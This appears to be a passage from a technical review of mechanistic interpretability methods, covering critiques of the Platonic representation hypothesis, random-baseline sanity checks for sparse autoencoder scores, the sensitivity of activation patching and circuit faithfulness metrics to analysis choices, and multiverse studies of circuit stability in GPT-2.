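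These explanations are compatible. Enlarging the collection changes the quantity being estimated from agreement on rough neighbourhoods to agreement on fine ones. The comparison with models of the same kind shows that fine agreement is possible, and that it is mostly missing between vision models and language models.

The captions may explain some of this. Two vision models receive the same photograph, but a language model receives only a caption, which may leave out details such as a car's angle. Koepke and colleagues tested this with generated captions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into classes. Longer captions improved the agreement, but it levelled off at 100 to 250 words and stayed well below the agreement between two vision models.

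The size of the remaining gap depended on the measure. Calibrated CKA between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of its value for two vision models. For the rank correlation between the two networks' pairwise distances, the figure was only 51% to 58%, but it was 77% to 85% when the group calculated the correlation separately within each class. This smaller relative gap within classes fits poorly with their conclusion that the models share broad categories and differ mainly in the detail within them.

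Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continues in newer language models. They fitted a line to the models from 2024 and used it to predict how closely stronger models would match the vision model DINOv2. When they measured language ability with four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted worse than the newer models' average did. With tests closer to ordinary text prediction, it explained 30% to 49% of the variation. The agreement may have levelled off because DINOv2 stayed the same, and they left scaling both kinds of model together to later work.

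### Common ground and the authors' answers

All four later papers reproduce the original rise in neighbour overlap when they keep the original test set, activation preprocessing and ten neighbours. None disputes that vision and language models agree more than chance would predict, or that the agreement is far from complete. They also accept that raw CKA scores are unreliable for comparing networks of different widths.

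Researchers disagree about how much agreement would count as convergence. Shi and colleagues point out that the simplified theory behind the Platonic hypothesis predicts that ideal networks agree on every distance between inputs, while its main evidence concerns only which inputs are neighbours. Many different sets of distances produce the same neighbours, so even a perfect overlap in neighbours would not show that networks agree on every distance.

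Huh and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these critiques, though Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of Huh's co-authors, for discussing the disagreements openly. Gröger and colleagues do not appear to have answered the objection to their calibration either, but Shi and colleagues published it only in October 2026.

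## Sparse autoencoder features and the scores that certify them

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break a network's activations into parts, called features, that a person may be able to understand. Researchers judge these features with a few standard scores. In 2025 and 2026, two groups found that some of these scores hardly fell when the language model, or part of the autoencoder, was random.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

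Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. This can work if only a few features are active at a time.

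An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations,

z = ReLU(W x + b),

and its decoder rebuilds x by adding up the feature directions dᵢ in those amounts:

x̂ = c + Σ zᵢ dᵢ.

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The second term pushes most feature activations to zero. A common variant, TopK, drops this term and keeps only the k largest activations for each token. The dictionary usually has many times more features than the layer has units, for example 73,728 features for 2,304 units.

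This objective has no term for human concepts or for what the network's later layers do with the activations. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working but found no satisfactory one. Instead, they read the features, counted how often they fired, measured the reconstruction error and tested the method on toy models.

### Four scores and the claims they support

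| Score | What it measures | Usual inference from a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | How closely the reconstruction matches the activations | The dictionary contains the network's own features |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict from a short description where a feature is active | The features correspond to concepts people understand |
| Sparse probing | The accuracy of a linear probe that uses only one feature or a few | Single features isolate concepts such as sentiment |
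| Causal editing | Whether swapping feature activations changes one fact and leaves others alone | The network uses the features, and uses them separately |

Explained variance is the R² score used for the world maps, applied to the reconstruction. It equals

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²,

and a few enormous activations can dominate it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), standard autoencoders for GPT-2 left only 0.7% of the total variance unexplained, but 15% of the part that the paper classes as content. Another setting produced autoencoders with an average of 0.05 active features per token, which is almost none. They still explained 95% of the total variance, and none of the content.

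In automated interpretability, a language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a description such as "terms related to measurements". A second model then uses the description to predict which passages activate the feature (detection), whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate it (fuzzing), or how strong the activations are (simulation). The method is appealing because it can describe features at scale. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that its pipeline could describe 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

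Researchers usually test causal editing with RAVEL, which uses facts about things such as cities. They replace some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others.

### Readable features in random transformers

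Random weights can serve as a null model for autoencoders, as they did for probes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on four altered versions of them:

- all weights random, with the same mean and variance as in each trained weight matrix;
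- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- the model's actual starting weights, before any training;
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token gets a fresh random embedding.

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control's scores stayed near chance. The random networks' reconstruction scores were also generally closer to the trained model's than to the control's. In the smallest models, however, features from random networks scored noticeably lower than those from trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

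The control shows that the readable features depend on each word having the same embedding every time it occurs. Random layers do not erase that embedding, as in the film-review test on BERT. An autoencoder can therefore find the trace that a word such as "file" leaves, and "the word file" is an easy and accurate description of the resulting feature. When every occurrence gets a fresh embedding, there is no consistent trace to find.

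Heap and colleagues offer two accounts of why random layers leave such features intact. The first is that they preserve sparse structure already in the input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly inactive features and D holds their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

One possible explanation is that random networks preserve sparse structure already in their input, so the directions change but the same few features are active. Another is that random networks add sparse structure of their own. In toy experiments, data became easier to reconstruct from a few features after passing through a random two-layer network, even when the data were Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

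Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023, shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the group could not make sense of them. The group concluded that training creates a richer structure than the text alone would produce. This is compatible with the later result, because people reading the features can see a difference that does not show up in an average score.

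### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised the autoencoder instead, to test whether an autoencoder has to find good features to score well.

The first experiment used artificial data whose true features were known. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each data point combined about 20 of them. In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. Four types of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance in this version, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

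The features the autoencoders recovered in the realistic version were almost all common ones, which helps explain the high reconstruction score. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activations. An autoencoder can therefore explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the features. The test doesn't measure what share of a real model's features an autoencoder misses. The test's features were active independently of one another, unlike real ones, and TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations.

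For the real activations, the group trained three restricted autoencoders alongside each ordinary one:

- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when each feature should fire.
- With a frozen encoder, each feature responds to a random direction in the activations. Training adjusts only its threshold and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but their cosine with their random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. After each training step, the researchers project any that have strayed further back to the limit.

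In the headline comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B show that these figures don't all come from the same baseline.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
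|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which was much worse at editing, and the editing figure from the soft-frozen decoder, which was worse at probing. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. Each average came from only three training runs.

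The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A feature with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so each feature can align strongly with a real direction in the activations while meeting the 0.8 constraint. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has almost no chance of being able to reach a given true direction, but they count only near-complete alignment. The encoder can also learn when each feature fires, which is what the interpretability score measures. This baseline's score of 0.88 is therefore weak evidence that random features look interpretable. The frozen encoder is a stricter test, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

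Two of the scores also have baselines well above zero. For probing, guessing gives 0.50, and picking the best of 73,728 features for each concept raises the score further, since some will match the concept by chance. For editing, an edit that does nothing changes none of the target facts and preserves all the others, which gives a score of about 0.5. One frozen autoencoder for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and scored at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained one. On that layer, the editing score hardly distinguishes a working autoencoder from a broken one. On the Gemma layer in the table, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to the score for doing nothing, while the trained autoencoder's 0.72 is well above it.

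### The same feature, scored again

A score for a feature should also come out about the same when someone repeats the measurement. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They used four collections of text, five random draws of example passages, two models to write the descriptions, and three rewordings of each description. They compared the results using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC),

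ICC = between / (between + within),

where "between" is the variance of scores from one feature to another and "within" is the variance of repeated scores for the same feature. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the coefficient is 0.75, which researchers usually call good. Below 0.5 is poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores for a feature agree no better than scores for different features.

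The table gives the coefficients for Pythia, then Apertus. Purity, the fourth score, measures whether a feature's strongest activations occur only in passages that express the described concept.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
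| Describing model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores remained reliable when only the wording changed, and detection scores also remained reliable when a different model wrote the descriptions. No score was reliable across draws of examples or collections of text. Some variation between collections can be legitimate, because a feature for legal terms will look different in computer code. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text, and a change of collection cannot explain the instability across random draws from one collection.

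The problem matters most in practice to anyone who picks out the best features. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw of examples overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. The problem also affects comparisons between types of autoencoder. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues treat these shares as approximate because they did not test every combination of choices. They also used only one scoring model and one layer per language model.

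A coefficient can be low because the scores are noisy or because the features barely differ. Averaging over more draws can reduce the noise. By the standard formula for averaged measurements, detection on Pythia would need about 14 draws to raise its coefficient from 0.18 to 0.75. Simulation's coefficient was about zero, so by the same formula averaging would not solve the problem.

Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, which was unreliable under all four changes. This does not overturn their result, because they compared averages over 100 features, and averages moved much less than individual scores. But a single feature's fuzzing score is poor evidence that the network learned that feature.

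### Measures that separate trained networks from random ones

The first version of the paper by Heap and colleagues had a more provocative title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and people who build autoencoders objected to its implication. A forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, quotes Leo Gao, who led an influential study of large autoencoders. Gao blamed the evaluation methods and offered to bet that features from random networks are "qualitatively much worse" than those from trained ones. Another commenter pointed out that single-token features are the easiest for a language model to describe, and that all three random-network features sampled in the paper's appendix were of this kind. The commenter had found a feature in a trained model that tracked position in the text, and argued that no autoencoder would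 find it in a random one.

Heap and colleagues' own data support much of this. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as features came to depend less on single words, but stayed low in random models. High entropy alone does not indicate quality, because the noise control had the highest entropy, but entropy combined with a good interpretability score separates all three cases. The current version of the paper states that autoencoders may well capture more from trained networks than from random ones, and that the average scores do not show this.

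Other measures also distinguish trained networks from randomised ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains autoencoders on the input and output of a network component so that each output feature depends on few input features. These dependencies were sparser in trained language models than in randomised ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features directly in a model's units, without an autoencoder. Of 175 candidate features, its test found none in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B and 11 in a random Mistral 7B. This test is more discriminating than fuzzing, although the paper used only one random version of each model.

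Bricken and colleagues had used a test that depends more directly on the network. An autoencoder is trained only on a layer's activations, not on what later layers do with them, so if a feature's effect on the output matches its description, the text alone cannot explain the match. One of their features fired mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and fixing it at a high value made the model produce Arabic script after a list of numbers. They chose this feature partly because it was easy to test, so it shows that such features exist but not how common they are.

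Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 layer from different random starts. They counted a feature as recurring if another run contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The stable features also scored higher on detection, and the unstable ones more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

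To explain their results, Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary autoencoders may barely move their directions from the random starting points. In one run, the explained variance had nearly levelled off after 5% of training, while most directions had hardly changed. But directions that stayed close to independent random starting points would seldom match across runs, and most features in the GPT-2 autoencoders did match, so the explanation cannot hold for most of them. It may still hold for some features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict a component's output from its input. Features that matched one of the network's own neurons had moved far from their starting directions, while the rest had a median cosine of 0.48 to theirs.

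A feature's recurrence across training runs is also limited evidence of what the model learned. An autoencoder trained repeatedly on a random network might find the same single-token features each time, because the embeddings are the same. Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2's predictions are therefore more informative than the recurrence rate.

### Whether the scores or the features fail

A high interpretability score does not show that the language model learned the feature. A feature for the word "file" in a random network can be readable, and so correctly receive a high score. What explained variance can show depends on the null model. It clearly separated trained autoencoders from restricted ones, but often failed to separate trained language models from random ones. It can therefore help to show that an autoencoder fits its data, but not that the data contain anything the language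 model learned.

Some sparse autoencoder features recur across training runs and affect the output as their descriptions predict, which random baselines do not explain. Others appear in almost no other run and have little effect when removed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that even these unstable features span similar subspaces in every run, so the autoencoders may be dividing the same region of activation space in different ways. If so, the region is a property of the network, but the individual features depend on the random seed.

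Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and their results support that reading. But the synthetic test still leaves a problem that better scoring of individual features cannot solve, because a dictionary could contain only genuine features and still miss most of the network's rarer ones.

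## Where facts are stored and which circuit does the work

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to study what a network represents. To find which of its parts produce a given answer, they change activations inside the network and measure the effect on its output. The results of these experiments can also depend on their settings. Two well-known findings, about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts and how GPT-2 small predicts a name, changed when other researchers altered the settings.

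### Activation patching

Each layer of these models has two parts. Attention heads move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Activation patching measures how much one of these parts contributes to an answer, using three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", saves its activations and records the probability of "Seattle".
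2. In the corrupted run, the researcher damages the subject of the prompt, for instance by adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and records the new, usually lower, probability.
3. In the patched run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but replaces one activation with its saved value from the clean run.

The effect of that activation is

P_patched(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle).

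If the three probabilities are 40%, 10% and 25%, the activation restores 15 of the 30 percentage points lost. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of where the important activations are.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) called this method causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and applied it to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the model's state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. But a state is the sum of everything that earlier layers have added for that token, so this result does not show which layers contributed the information behind this recovery.

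They therefore patched the MLPs and attention separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and only 1.6 for attention. In another test, they froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted condition. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring states in higher layers helped about as much as before. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

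*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the tracing on another model, GPT-J, with 501 facts. It found a similar structure, but attention in the earliest layers also had a strong effect at the last subject token. The replication also used noise, so it could not show whether the result depended on noise.

### Noise, scores and windows

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied three of the settings. They first replaced the noise with a swap of subjects, changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". On 145 pairs of such prompts, the peak in the MLP effects around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL was two to five times higher with noise than with the swap.

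Noise can remove even the information that the subject is a famous building, while a swap removes only the information about which building it is. Some of the larger effect found with noise may come from restoring general information about the subject, not the particular fact. Zhang and Nanda prefer swaps because noise puts the network into states that did not occur in training, but they do not call the results from noise illusory. Noise does not always give the sharper peak. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, the swap's peak was up to four times sharper.

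The second setting was the score, which can be either the probability of "Paris" or the logit of "Paris" (its value before softmax) minus the logit of "Rome". The table shows the total effect of the MLPs at the last subject token, divided by their total effect at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Swapped words | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

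The last subject token stood out much more when the score was a probability. With noise and logit differences, the middle tokens had the larger total effect. The importance of the last subject token, a central part of the 2022 hypothesis, therefore depends on the score.

The third setting was the number of layers restored together. Meng and colleagues restored a sliding window of several neighbouring MLPs. Zhang and Nanda restored the same MLPs one at a time and added up the effects. With the original noise and probability score, the peak effect of restoring a window was 1.40 to 1.75 times higher than this sum. Restoring single layers gave a weak peak in the middle of the network or none, whichever corruption and score they used.

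Measuring effects in probability can by itself make the effect of restoring several layers together exceed the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 2% in the corrupted run, and restoring any one of three layers adds 1 to its logit. Each layer alone raises the probability to 5.3%, so the three separate effects add up to 9.8 points. Restoring all three adds 3 to the logit and raises the probability to 29.1%, an effect of 27.1 points, even though each layer contributes the same amount to the logit as before. This cannot be the whole explanation, because restoring a window of layers usually gave higher peaks with other scores too. The layers may also do part of the computation jointly, or restoring a window may block corrupted information that would otherwise get through.

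The evidence still supports some role for the early and middle MLPs in recalling facts. With noise, effects were also concentrated there in GPT-2 large, and the swap weakened the peak but did not always remove it. The evidence that this role is confined to a few layers and one token is much weaker.

Meng and colleagues' second argument for the location was that they could edit facts there. They changed the weights of one middle MLP to make the model, for example, place the Space Needle in Paris. On one benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so this score is weak evidence of where the fact was stored. The method's advantage was that its edits carried over to rewordings while leaving other facts alone. Even this advantage shows only that a layer is a good place to write a fact. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) cites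 a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, who found that causal tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit.

### A circuit for choosing a name

The most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as:

"When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for"

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 small does this with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. A few "negative name mover" heads make the correct answer less likely.

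Zhang and Nanda compared forms of patching on this circuit. When they corrupted only the second "John", patching single heads found at most one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first two names, five of six combinations of corruption and score found all three, but none found the heads that steer attention away from "John". Each corruption reveals the part of the circuit that handles the information it removed.

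The probability score can also miss heads that lower the probability of the correct name. After a swap, that probability averaged only 0.03, so patching a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. The group counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here required a fall of 0.027. One negative name mover lowered the probability by only 0.022, so it was not detected. The group did detect it using logit differences, which have no such lower limit.

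This circuit also provided the best evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name movers' attention to "Mary" averaged 0.58. With noise on the second "John", their attention averaged 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Restoring the heads that steer this attention recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

### What a faithfulness score measures

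To test a whole circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and check how well the rest reproduces the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as

100 × (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference),

with both differences averaged over many sentences. Their circuit scored 87%.

"Disabling" a component can mean setting its output to zero, replacing it with an average over other sentences, or replacing it with its value on one other sentence. A researcher can also change a head's output for every later component (ablating a node) or only for one of them (ablating an edge). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six such choices and finds that no two of seven earlier studies made all of them the same way. It then varies the choices for the circuit above.

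| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use one other sentence instead of an average | Lower, though statistically clear only for nodes |
| Ablate at every token position instead of selected ones | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the average activation | Higher |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so the test that best matches their description ablates edges at specific positions. The median score in that test was well over 100%. A score above 100% is a mismatch with the full model, because it means the circuit prefers "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. The components left out of the circuit were therefore reducing that preference.

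The last row of the table comes from arithmetic alone. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the original formula gives 100%. But the circuit scores 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, which average 137.5%. The real scores also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

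Even a network with a known algorithm can have more than one correct circuit, depending on how researchers remove an edge. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. This edge is outside the circuit if researchers replace its activation with the value from another input, which changes nothing, but inside it if they set the activation to zero, which destroys the position information. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods that worked by replacing activations, but compared the results with the circuit defined by zeros, so all three appeared to make mistakes. All three perfectly recovered the circuit defined by replacement, once two of them had been adapted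 to work on edges.

The choice of ablation therefore helps define what is being estimated. If activations outside the circuit are set to zero, the circuit for the sentence about John and Mary has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Replacing those activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that behavior, so the circuit only has to determine which name the model outputs.

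### Testing circuits against hypotheses

A percentage does not show how faithful a circuit should be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher. The group allowed the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
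- Independence: if the researcher disables the circuit, the performance of what is left should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

They applied these tests to six circuits. Two were in compiled transformers. The other four each perform one task: continuing a repeated sequence (induction), predicting a variable name in Python documentation, choosing a year later than a given one, or identifying the indirect object.

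| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (both) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better or worse but not by how much, so a circuit that is very slightly worse on every prompt will fail. A circuit may also pass only because the test was too weak to find a difference, and the group did not measure how often this happens.

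Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so its faithfulness is not due to chance. However, they could remove about 20% of its edges, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

One result depended on the type of ablation. Replacing activations with those from a sentence with swapped words did less damage when applied to the entire model than when applied to either of these two circuits alone. Replacing every activation amounts to running the model normally on the other sentence, whereas replacing only some of them mixes the two sentences. Setting the activations to zero instead removed the anomaly.

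### Circuits from resampled data

All these tests start from a circuit that someone has already found. Méloux and colleagues asked whether a search would find the same circuit again. Automatic searches estimate every edge's effect for each of many inputs, average the results and keep the edges with the largest averages. They first measured the effects exactly, but only in GPT-2 small because this took so much computation. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was about half its mean.

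Most searches use a faster approximation that multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to small changes in that activation. With this method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the signal-to-noise ratio for a single input was below 1.

Averaging reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent inputs has a standard error of only 10% of the mean, so inputs with a low ratio individually can still give a reliable average. A low ratio matters most for edges close to the cut-off, where a small error determines whether an edge is in the circuit.

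To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times, with replacement, and searched for the circuit again each time. They compared circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56. Two 100-edge circuits with this overlap would share about 72 edges. The overlap was higher for newly generated datasets (0.79) and reworded prompts (0.80). New data should change a circuit at least as much as resampled old data does, so the resampling may overstate the instability.

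Changing the search settings had larger effects. On the later-year task in a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086, but disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of the inputs. On the indirect-object task, seven combinations gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges that disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of inputs. None of these circuits explains the behaviour well, so the differences between them reveal little about how the model does the task.

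### 15,840 analyses of one task

Mahale ran a multiverse analysis of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, varying all the main analysis choices together. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such documents are of little use if two competent analysts would write contradictory ones. Mahale fixed the analysis plan and thresholds before the main run, and took every option from a published implementation.

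| Choice | Options |
|---|---:|
| What the search optimises | 7 |
| How to ablate | 7 |
| Which altered sentences to use | 4 |
| How to score a circuit | 4 |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 |
| Version of the prompts | 2 |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 |

Some ablation methods use no altered sentences, so the plan contained 18,480 combinations. A bug in the software library made one search objective crash on every attempt, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these (52%), and the other 7,561 each gave a circuit.

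The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. That is far above chance, since two random circuits of 200 edges, the median size, would overlap by about 0.3%. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short conclusion stating which layers were most involved (early, middle or late) and how widely the circuit spread through the model. If n_c circuits out of N lead to conclusion c, the share of pairs with different conclusions is

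1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

The result was 73%, compared with the 89% that nine equally common conclusions would have given. The most common conclusion, a widely spread circuit in the early layers, accounted for 41% of the circuits. The next most common, a sparse circuit in the late layers, accounted for 28%.

No single choice accounted for the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits found with the same score, 59% of pairs still differed, and fixing any other choice reduced the disagreement less. Fixing the random sample of prompts made almost no difference. The choice of ablation and altered sentences explained most of the variation in circuit size but little of the variation in the conclusions.

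Circuit size mattered more than any of the seven choices. When Mahale left size out of the conclusion and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, 27% of pairs still disagreed about which layers were most involved. The figure was nearly the same when the conclusion included size.

| Edges in the circuit | Pairs that differ, found circuits | Pairs that differ, random circuits |
|---|---:|---:|
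| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

About 89% of the same-size pairs come from circuits with exactly 10 or 10,000 edges. The 27% is therefore mostly an average of 45% for the 10-edge circuits and 0% for the 10,000-edge circuits, which include so much of the model that they all lead to the same conclusion. At every size from 10 to 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of pairs differed.

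With size held fixed, the circuits were more stable than random ones: 27% of pairs differed, compared with 42% of random pairs. So the searches do find something about the model. But this advantage comes from circuits of up to 200 edges. Larger random circuits lead to the same conclusion simply because they touch almost every component. The same effect made random circuits look more stable when Mahale pooled all sizes.

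The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper came out. Discards were also very uneven across the four scores. One kept nearly all its circuits and another lost 78%, so one score supplied 52% of the final set instead of the planned 25%. All the searches used gradient-based methods, so the results include the approximation noise that Méloux and colleagues measured and may not apply to circuits traced by hand. Each setting came from published work, but some combinations may be ones that no analyst would choose.

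### Error or redundancy

Two different circuits for one behaviour may mean that at least one is wrong. They may also both be right, if the network has several ways to produce the same answer. The simplest case is the network from *The Dead Salmons*, in which nodes A and B both copy the input X and the output is

Y = A or B.

Let p be the probability that X is 1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calculates how often each possible circuit gives the wrong output when the researcher sets the nodes outside it to 0. The last column below repeats the calculation with those nodes set to 1.

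| Circuit | Error, other nodes set to 0 | Error, other nodes set to 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 1 − p |
| B | 0 | 1 − p |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | p | 1 − p |

Three circuits are perfect when ablated with zeros, but only the complete circuit is perfect when ones are used instead. The ablation value therefore determines whether there is a single answer to which circuit is perfect.

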